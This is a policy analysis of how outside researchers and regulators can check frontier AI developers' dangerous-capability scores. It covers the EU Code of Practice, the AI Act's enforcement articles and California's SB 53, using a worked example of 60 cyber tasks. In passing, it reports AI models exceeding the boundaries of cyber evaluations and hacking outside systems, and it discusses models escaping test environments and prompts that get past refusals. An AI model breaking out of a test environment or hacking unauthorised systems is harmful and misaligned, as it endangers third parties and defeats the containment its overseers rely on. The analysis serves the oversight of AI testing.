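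Measure 3.5 does not mention output probabilities, activations, gradients or fine-tuning. In the terms Charnock and colleagues use, it gives evaluators black-box access, though to an unusually useful version of the model. The developer may provide access through an interface, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. Publishing the parameters gives researchers far more than the measure requires, because they can inspect and retrain the model and keep a copy after the developer retires it. But companies normally publish the version that refuses harmful requests. If a helpful-only version also exists, the developer must still give evaluators access to it, but can do so on its premises without publishing it.

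The Code sets no minimum number of evaluators, queries or days of access. It also does not require the developer to keep an old version running. The duty covers the most capable version on the market, so an update can replace the version described in the system card and prevent outside researchers from reproducing the reported results.

### Who gets in

The developer must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ for each of the three items. For example, a company could give fifty university groups access to the released version but only three access to the helpful-only version.

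Stricter conditions for the helpful-only version are reasonable. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Some cyber evaluations are deliberately run with lowered safeguards. An applicant who wants to give hacking tasks to a helpful-only model should have to show that the practice systems are sealed off from the internet.

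A rejected applicant that meets the published criteria can point to them, but the measure does not require the developer to give reasons, decide by a deadline or disclose how many applicants it admitted. If the criteria were so strict that nobody met them, the developer would not have its "adequate number" of evaluators, but only the AI Office could press the developer on this.

The only exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the same risk. A signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator is excused from outside evaluation before release, but it must still accept applications from researchers afterwards. In that case, the applicants may be the first outsiders to test the model for that risk.

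The exemption depends entirely on how the model compares with its reference model. The Code does not let a developer offer researchers a different model instead, although the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu could be read that way because it describes the exemption as applying when "equivalently safe models are made available". A reference model released before July 2025 may never have been open to outside researchers either.

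### What the developer may do with the results

Developers may access, store and analyse the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. They may not train their models on the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

This is looser than the rule for tests before release, when the developer needs permission even to store or analyse the data. The difference makes sense when several outside groups are using a model without safeguards, because the developer can notice if somebody asks for a working attack on a real company. It can also read the transcripts when an outsider's score contradicts its own.

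The drawback is that the developer sees the evaluator's private tasks. The ban on training keeps those tasks out of the next model's training data, but staff who have read them know what outsiders are testing and could write similar ones. The ban also covers safety training, so if an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, the developer needs permission before training the model on that exchange.

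### Protection from retaliation

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The glossary does not define the phrase. A lawsuit over the terms of service and a suspended account are obvious examples. To keep the protection, evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly allowed it.
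- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not intentionally do anything with their access that would seriously endanger public safety and security.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed beforehand does not count as a threat.
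- They follow the developer's published procedure for responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities.

The word "intentionally" matters for cyber tests. An evaluator running 60 hacking tasks on a helpful-only model will look much like an attacker in the developer's logs. Testing on properly sealed-off practice systems should satisfy the public-safety condition. If the model still escaped, as in the incidents OpenAI reported, the evaluator would have to rely on the escape being unintentional.

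The protection seems to cover only evaluators whom the developer has admitted. A researcher who buys an ordinary account and tests the model without applying can't rely on it. An evaluator probably couldn't enforce the promise in court either, because the Code is voluntary, so evaluators would be wise to have the promise repeated in their access agreement. Even then, a developer could punish an unwelcome finding by rejecting the evaluator's application for its next model, and the Code leaves open whether that counts as retaliation.

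### The 30-business-day rule

The disclosure procedure must state that the developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of the findings.

The developer may delay publication further if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not limit the extension or specify who decides that it is necessary, so the developer presumably decides first. The exception makes sense for a working method of removing a model's safeguards, which attackers could copy. It would be hard to apply to a score alone, because learning that a model solved 24 of 60 tasks would not help an attacker, though it might embarrass a developer that had reported 18.

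The rule gives evaluators more freedom to publish than they have in testing before release, when their contracts largely determine what they may publish. A developer could still try to put a confidentiality clause in the access agreement, but a clause that kept the score secret indefinitely would conflict with the disclosure procedure that the developer has to publish.

### What companies have offered so far

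OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It describes how the company follows the Code, and cites its network of outside red-teamers and its work with the US and UK government testing institutes. It mentions no selection criteria for researchers and no programme that gives them a helpful-only version after release.

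In an account of its external testing, OpenAI described letting a panel of invited subject-matter experts try a helpful-only model to supplement its own capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* programme was open to applications from safety researchers, but it covered models that were not yet released and predates the Code.

Other programmes give vetted customers fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for defensive security work. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* reports that verified defenders in that programme can use less restricted versions of GPT-5.5. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to roughly 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows more detailed answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocks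 help with weapons. Customers get these models for their own work, not to evaluate them, and any remaining blocks would lower a model's score in a test of dangerous abilities. But the programmes weaken the objection that companies cannot vet outsiders for such access, since OpenAI already checks biosafety and security controls before it admits life-science users.

OpenAI has also widened access to its ordinary products, offering 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the offer was aimed at mathematics and the sciences, and did not meet AI researchers' request for model weights and training data. Measure 3.5 would give these researchers the less restricted version of the model, but normally not its weights or training data. OpenAI (2026) also launched a public bounty for safety flaws in its products,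 and the Code lists such bounties as an example of a monitoring method.

Companies have their own reasons to want this testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it manages risk under the Code, treats the results of a one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. It also describes many risks of harmful manipulation as better suited to measures such as monitoring after release than to evaluations before it. If a developer tests little for manipulation before release, outside researchers may produce some of the first solid evidence on it.

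The European Commission's page on the Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate or which criteria are suitable. A Commission spokesperson's remarks on Mythos, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, concerned the Commission's own access. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that companies can use as a model for their own documents, with a heading for independent external evaluators under post-release monitoring.

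### The 60 cyber tasks after release

Suppose the developer has released its flagship model and reported that it solved 18 of 60 cyber tasks. A university group applies under Measure 3.5 and gets access to both the released version and the helpful-only version through an interface. If the developer has not updated the model since its own test, the group has the version the developer tested.

It does not have the 60 tasks, the marking program, the prompts or the scaffolding. Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to test sets for the full risk assessment, but Measure 3.5 does not extend that entitlement to testing after release. Lacking these materials matters more than it used to. OpenAI explained in its recommendations for outside evaluations that many earlier tests put a question to the model and judged the answer, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps.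 On a three-hour hacking task, the software around the model can greatly affect the score.

The group could reproduce part of the score if some of the tasks were public. Suppose 20 of the 60 tasks came from a published set and the developer used publicly available scaffolding. Suppose also that its system card gave the prompts and settings and reported 8 of those 20 as solved. The group could then run those 20 tasks on the helpful-only version, which outsiders can seldom use otherwise. A result of 7 or 9 would support the developer's figure.

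The group would still need enough free use of the model. Twenty tasks with five three-hour attempts each take up to 300 hours, or twelve and a half days if the developer allows only one attempt at a time. Access is supposed to be "adequate", but unlike Appendix 3.4, Measure 3.5 does not require a computing budget that allows for parallel runs and reruns. If the free allowance covered only one attempt per task, the group could not reproduce a score based on five.

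If all 60 tasks are private, the group has to write its own. It might write 40 and find that the helpful-only version solves 18 of them and the released version solves 6. This would show that the safeguards greatly reduce the model's performance on those tasks. Like any independent evaluation, it would not show whether the developer's result of 18 out of 60 was right.

The model is on the market during this process. If the group gets access two months after release, tests for four weeks and then waits the full 30 business days, the public learns the result about four and a half months after release, six weeks after the developer does. If the result seriously undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the developer must update its Model Report and reassess the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. It can do this for a model that runs on its own servers,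 but it cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

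## What the European AI Office receives, and what it can test itself

Every signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report for each systemic-risk model it releases. The report contains much more about the developer's tests than the public gets. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand further records and test a model itself, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Act assigns some of these powers to the Commission and some to the AI Office, but the Office is part of the Commission, so the difference has little effect here.

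### The Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues set out the contents. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail its view that the model's risks are acceptable, give the safety margins it used, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed, and whether and how the outside evaluators' findings informed that decision.

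Measure 7.3 covers the tests. For the evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks, the developer must provide:

- all the results, including how the scores compare across model versions, across test settings and, where applicable, with human scores;
- a description of the tasks, of how it ran the test and of how it scored the answers;
- a description of its elicitation;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
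- a description of the access and other resources it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators.

The requirement to give all relevant results is the most useful for checking a score. A developer that ran the 60 cyber tasks three times and published the best run would have to report the other two. If it tested both a helpful-only version and the released version, it would have to report both the 30% score without refusal training and the 15% score with it. But the developer only has to describe its test. Measure 7.3 does not require it to hand over the tasks, the marking program or the scaffolding.

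Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to give the AI Office any available reports by the outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must show that one of the two exemptions applied. The duty to pass on reports is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so a badly drafted contract could keep an evaluator's findings from the AI Office as well as from the public. An evaluator who expects to disagree with the developer should make sure the contract allows disclosure to the AI Office.

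Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to the company require it. This exception could matter for an American company's tests of nuclear or biological abilities if some of the test material is classified.

The developer may also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report need only contain the justification for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It can omit test results, which fall under Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full results or any transcripts.

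Developers must keep the report current. For its most capable models, a company must send an updated version at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, the company will release a stronger model in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe to a reference model on every risk. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The AI Office must receive each update within five business days of the company approving it internally.

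### Who can review the transcripts

Five sample transcripts are too few to check a score. Suppose the model solved 12 of the 60 tasks, and the marking program wrongly marked one attempt as correct on each of six others. Six of the 300 transcripts then contain the error, and five chosen at random have just under a 10% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 90% chance of finding one, the AI Office would need about 95 transcripts.

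The AI Office can also request random samples, and the developer must then supply a "sufficiently large number" of them. The Code does not define this number, but it can sensibly be read as one large enough to find the errors that would change the result. It would be better for the AI Office to choose the attempts itself, because the Code otherwise leaves the random draw to the developer. The quickest check for this kind of error is to read every attempt that the developer counted as a success. Some of those transcripts may already be in the report, because the developer must include any that materially inform the understanding of a risk.

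Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results and strategies, for at least ten years after release. It does not mention transcripts. A developer that deleted its transcripts soon after release would have trouble answering a later request for samples, but it would not clearly have broken Measure 10.1.

Few others can review the developer's transcripts. An outside evaluator working before release may receive past results under Appendix 3.4, but has no explicit right to the full records. Researchers who get access after release have only the transcripts of their own tests.

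Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish at most a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. No summary is required for models that are similarly safe to a reference model. A developer that publishes a figure such as "18 of 60" in its system card gives more detail than Measure 10.2 clearly requires.

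### When the Commission may demand records or test a model

A company that has not signed the Code does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report, and a signatory might leave something out of its report. In either case, the Commission can request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request can cover the documentation that the developer drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information needed to assess compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

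The 60 tasks, the marking program and all 300 transcripts should count as necessary information, because the Commission can hardly judge whether a test meets the standard in Article 55 without seeing the test. A developer could reply that a thorough description is enough, though this argument would be stronger for a well-known public benchmark than for a private set of tasks.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, and must consult the AI Board in both cases. It may assess whether the developer complies with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level. This second ground requires neither a suspected breach nor an earlier request for documents.

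The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can help start both procedures. It can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks. It can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Article 92 lists such an alert as a particular reason to investigate systemic risk, but the AI Office can also investigate without one.

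Models released before August 2025 have a grace period until August 2027, so the Commission would have little to measure if it evaluated their compliance before then. Article 92 contains no similar delay for an investigation of systemic risk, but it is less certain whether the Commission could already use the article to investigate an older model. The question will matter less as companies replace those models.

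### What access the Commission can order

Article 92 mentions access through interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On its own, that wording would have left room for long arguments about model versions and usage limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, settles many of them. It lets the Commission order access to:

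- the model's weights, or parameters;
- the source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system during an interaction, to inspect and modify it;
- anything else that the company's own employees can reach.

The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand a model's weights just to ask it multiple-choice questions. Even with that limit, the Commission's right of access is much stronger than any the Code gives an outside evaluator. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission may specify how fast the model must answer and how many requests it must handle.

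The regulation does not mention helpful-only versions, but if the developer's employees used one for their own test, the Commission can ask for the same access. Without it, the model's refusals would materially impede a test of dangerous abilities. If no such version exists, a skilled team with the weights could try to train the refusals away. A developer might contest such retraining because the regulation does not expressly provide for it.

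The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Like the Code's limits on storing outside evaluators' data, this protects the test questions but makes it harder for the developer to notice misuse. The Commission itself would have to watch for a model breaking out of the test environment.

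The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can take them directly from the scientific panel, choose them through an open call, or keep a standing list. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic ban might exclude many of the people who know how to run these tests. A developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

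### What the Commission can do with the results

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request where necessary and appropriate. It may ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and representatives in the EU. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

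The first item on this list omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models, so as worded it does not let the Commission order a company to repeat a bad test. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for risk-reducing measures, but the text does not require one before it asks for a recall. A developer can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may then make those commitments binding.

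Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A developer can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring a request for information and ignoring a requested measure are separate grounds for a fine.

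Giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" is also a ground for a fine, but the Act lists it alongside requests under Article 91, so it might not cover a wrong score in a Model Report that the company sent under the Code. If the Commission then formally requests the same results and the company repeats the wrong score, the case for a fine is much clearer. The AI Office therefore has a reason to send a formal request even when it already has the document.

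Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures first, including keeping a model off the market. For these, it needs only a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the developer broke the Act.

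### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission had not gained access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in July the Commission still relied on negotiated access to American models.

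The new powers started just after a series of security incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission that their models had hacked into outside systems before the news became public. Officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

The first binding requests for information went out in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a more detailed account but dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of them. It describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, monitoring after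 release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

By that account, the figure of 30 mostly reflects a dispute about copyright and training data. The number of companies that had to answer questions about outside evaluation is not public and may be much smaller. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

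Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This fits the approach the Commission had announced in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, where it called informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserved its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Such talks may get a developer to fix a weak test faster than a formal procedure would, but they leave no public record of what the AI Office asked for or whether it received it.

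According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, and a request does not in itself establish a breach. Virkkunen also mentioned advice from the 60-member scientific panel, and guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this takes. Detailed guidance on time could help settle how firmly the Code's example of 20 business days applies.

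None of these reports mentions an evaluation under Article 92. This is only weak evidence that the AI Office has not begun one, because neither the article nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation.

### Staff and test environments

The AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The same staff have to read Model Reports, hold compliance dialogues and follow up on incidents. A serious cyber evaluation takes several specialists weeks, and cyberattack is only one of the Code's four specified risks. The AI Office would probably have to rely on appointed experts for much of the testing, or test only a few models a year.

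The AI Office also needs somewhere to run the tests. In September 2026 the Commission was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise. The Commission did not say which models or versions it would test. Until these environments are ready, it could work on the developer's own systems, since the implementing regulation allows access to the hosting infrastructure. The developer would then supply both the model and the test conditions, making the check less independent.

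A second project is instead meant to teach operators in critical sectors how to use AI safely. Under plans the European Commission published in July 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will create a secure platform with simulated environments for testing AI in cybersecurity. The simulated systems might still be useful for testing a model's hacking abilities, and ENISA already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

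### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It gives the AI Office considerable new powers over AI systems rather than models. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

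For those systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page lists powers that would help in checking a capability score. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The AI Office may order a company to retain data and documents, and may appoint outside experts and auditors.

The Omnibus left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged, so the AI Office does not have these inspection powers when it investigates a model itself. If it suspected that a company's chatbot broke the rules for AI systems, it could inspect the company's European offices and might come across relevant test records. It could not inspect them just to check a score for the underlying model. The power to order companies to keep data would have been especially useful for models, since a developer may delete the version it tested.

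### The 60 cyber tasks and the regulator

Suppose the Model Report gives the score as 18 out of 60, and one of the five sample transcripts shows a failed break-in on a task that the developer counted as solved. The AI Office asks for more samples and finds two similar cases. The Commission then uses Article 91 to request the tasks, the marking program, the scaffolding, the prompts and the records of every run.

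At that point the AI Office may not need the model. If it regrades all 300 transcripts and finds only 15 solved tasks, the reported score was wrong. It would need a new run to find out whether the 15 was a lucky result, whether the developer left out other runs, or whether the transcripts came from the version named in the report.

The Commission must rely on one of its two grounds to order that run. If the records leave real doubt about whether the developer tested its model properly, the Commission can argue that the information was insufficient to assess compliance. If it suspects that the model is better at hacking than the score suggests, it can investigate the systemic risk. A spot check of a score that nobody has questioned is harder to justify. The second ground may be broad enough to cover one, but the Commission would have to state its reasons, and the developer could argue that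 the access was disproportionate to them.

If the Commission has a valid ground, it could order everything needed for a reproduction. Its decision could specify the helpful-only version of the model, rule out usage limits and require capacity for ten parallel attempts. No outside evaluator working under the Code has as strong a claim to these materials.

The practical obstacles are more serious than the legal ones. The developer may no longer have the version it tested. The AI Office would also need people who can install 60 practice systems, keep a model without safeguards from escaping them, and work out whether the model or the server caused a failed attempt. It could hire such people, but there is no public record yet of it doing so and completing a test.

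If the new run gave 17, the Commission would have reproduced the score. It could announce this without revealing business secrets, because the developer had already published the figure, but no rule requires it to do so. If the run gave 30, the developer would have seriously understated the model's ability, and the Commission could use its own evaluation to ask for stronger safeguards under Article 93.

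## California: the SB 53 disclosure rule and the 2026 auditor laws

California does not require developers to let anyone test their models. Its main law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the organisations that assess and audit AI. SB 813 does not require developers to hire any of these organisations. An outsider in California therefore needs a developer's consent to rerun its tests, and gets only the access set out in their contract.

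### What developers must disclose about outside evaluators

SB 53, as published by the California Legislature, has two provisions on outside evaluators. Section 22757.12(a)(5) requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Under section 22757.12(c)(2)(C), the transparency report that the developer publishes before or at the release of each new model, often as part of a system card, must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

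That extent can be zero, so a developer could write in its framework that it relies on its own staff, report that no outsider tested the model, and comply with both provisions. Admitting this plainly fits the act's main purpose, which is transparency. Someone could still object that a company without outside evaluators has no "approach" to using them, and the act does tell courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the nearly final bill in much the same way as this paragraph does. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the committee wrote that developers had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and that the bill set no particular standard.

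A developer that does use outside evaluators may say very little about them. Any of these three invented statements would seem to satisfy the act, if true:

- "No third party evaluated this model."
- "Third-party experts contributed to our cyber evaluations."
- "An independent evaluator had the helpful-only version for 20 business days, reran our 60 cyber tasks and was free to publish. The model solved 17."

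The second is the least informative. It could refer to a month of independent testing or to a contractor who wrote two of the tasks. The act does not define "third-party evaluator" or require the evaluator to be independent. The developer also does not have to disclose which version the evaluator tested, for how long, or with what information. The act encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, but expressly does not require them to.

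The developer may not even have to report what the evaluator found. It must summarise the results of assessments that it conducted under its own framework, including outside tests if the framework provides for them. If the developer arranged a test separately, it can argue that it only has to mention the evaluator's involvement. A summary of the developer's own test can also be short. It could probably say that the model stayed below the developer's threshold for cyber risk and leave out the 18 of 60 figure.

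SB 53 gives legal force to any stronger promise a company makes, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework says an outside evaluator will repeat every dangerous-capability test on the helpful-only version, and the company skips one, the state can seek a penalty. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A commitment to use outside testers "when available and feasible", the phrase OpenAI has used, is almost impossible to break. A company can also weaken a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

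### Provisions that affect outside checks indirectly

Under section 22757.11(e), a developer does not "deploy" a model when it makes the model available to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Without this exception, a company that gave an evaluator an unreleased model might have had to publish its transparency report before the testing that the report was supposed to describe. The exception also covers sharing a helpful-only version with an evaluator, even if the company never intends to release it. It doesn't cover an early trial by customers, since their main purpose is to use the model.

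The ban on false statements is the provision most likely to matter when a score is wrong. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

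Suppose a developer runs its 60 cyber tasks three times, the model solves 18, 26 and 27, and the developer reports only the 18. The developer would struggle to argue that it acted in good faith. If the score was low because a faulty marking program rejected correct answers, the developer would have made an honest mistake, and the dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to publish the figure without reading the transcripts. The error must also be material. A miscount that lowers the score from 19 to 18 probably isn't material, unless the developer's threshold lies between those two scores.

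A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is of limited help to an investigator because the duty covers only what the company removed from a document, and a company required to publish only summaries will seldom include its tasks, prompts or transcripts. SB 53 does not require it to keep those. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers retain the results of their assessments.

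Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so an evaluator who finds a false score can report it but cannot sue the company under the act. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that maximum is 0.01% of revenue, compared with the 3% that the European Commission could impose. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue is also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no penalty for doing so.

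SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to demand test records or to test a model. An investigation would have to rely on powers under other laws or on the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, a court might order the company to hand over its transcripts, or even to let an expert rerun the test. This is probably the most direct way to force a rerun in California, but the state would have to sue before it had the best evidence.

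An employee is the most likely source of earlier evidence. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the act to the Attorney General. Legislators removed contractors from the definition of covered staff, and the committee noted in September 2025 that this left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. SB 53 therefore does not prevent a developer from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an outside evaluator from warning the state, though other laws might.

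Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The office must restrict access to these summaries to staff who need them, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The act does not require the office to check the underlying tests.

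SB 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give university researchers the computing time for long evaluations. The state must first fund it, and researchers would still need access to the model, so the cluster would be most useful for models whose parameters are public. The law also bans new local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which stops a city such as San Francisco from adding its own right of access for evaluators.

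### What the July 2025 version would have revealed

An earlier version of the bill would have given outsiders much more information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the bill's 8 July text and amendments that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted.

| Subject | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Act as signed |
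|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The developer describes how far outsiders can reproduce its assessments | No provision |
| Outside evaluators | The developer publishes the results of contracted outsiders' assessments, the time and extent of their access before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | The developer summarises the extent of their involvement |
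| Evaluators' contracts | No contract may stop an evaluator with reasonable cause from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation to the authorities | Protection for certain employees only |
| Yearly audit | From 2030 | No provision |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated and knowing violation that creates a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $1 million per violation |

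Under the reproducibility clause, a developer could have complied by stating that outsiders could not repeat its assessments at all. But the public would have known that, and a developer that falsely claimed its tests were reproducible would have risked a penalty. The disclosures about access would have been just as useful, because a reader who learns that an evaluator had five days and could not publish without permission will give the evaluation less weight.

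The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that the bill demanded too much detail. They wrote in a letter, which the committee quoted in July, that a framework should be able to change with the science and that whether outsiders can reproduce a finding may depend on the model. This is a fair objection to putting a general claim about reproducibility into a framework, which the company must then follow. Legislators could easily have addressed it by moving the disclosure to the transparency report, where the developer could answer separately for each model and test.

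The groups also warned that detailed disclosure would help attackers, and compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The comparison makes sense for measures that protect model weights, but disclosing that an evaluator had the model for five days would not help an attacker. A description of a biological test could be dangerous in some cases, but the July text already allowed redactions for public safety.

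The committee was too optimistic about one amendment. It wanted developers to publish the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous, partly so that outside experts could test models against them and verify the developers' reports. The final act keeps a version of this requirement. But if the threshold is solving 24 of 60 private tasks, an outsider who has neither the tasks nor the right version of the model cannot verify the developer's report.

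The legislators kept one reference to outside verification, but it concerns who the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. In doing so, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### The yearly audit planned for 2030

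One of the committee's July amendments would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol (the July bill's name for the framework), and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. The second task was a clever addition because a company can avoid violations by writing a vague protocol.

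The auditor would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety. The developer would have had to provide everything it had produced to comply with the act, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The public would have seen only combined, anonymised audit information, in a yearly state report. An auditor who broke the rules could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

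Such an audit could have supported transcript review. If a developer had promised in its protocol to attempt each cyber task five times with the helpful-only version, the auditor could reasonably have asked for all 300 transcripts to check that it had. But "materials" probably did not include the model itself, and the auditor was not responsible for determining whether the score was right.

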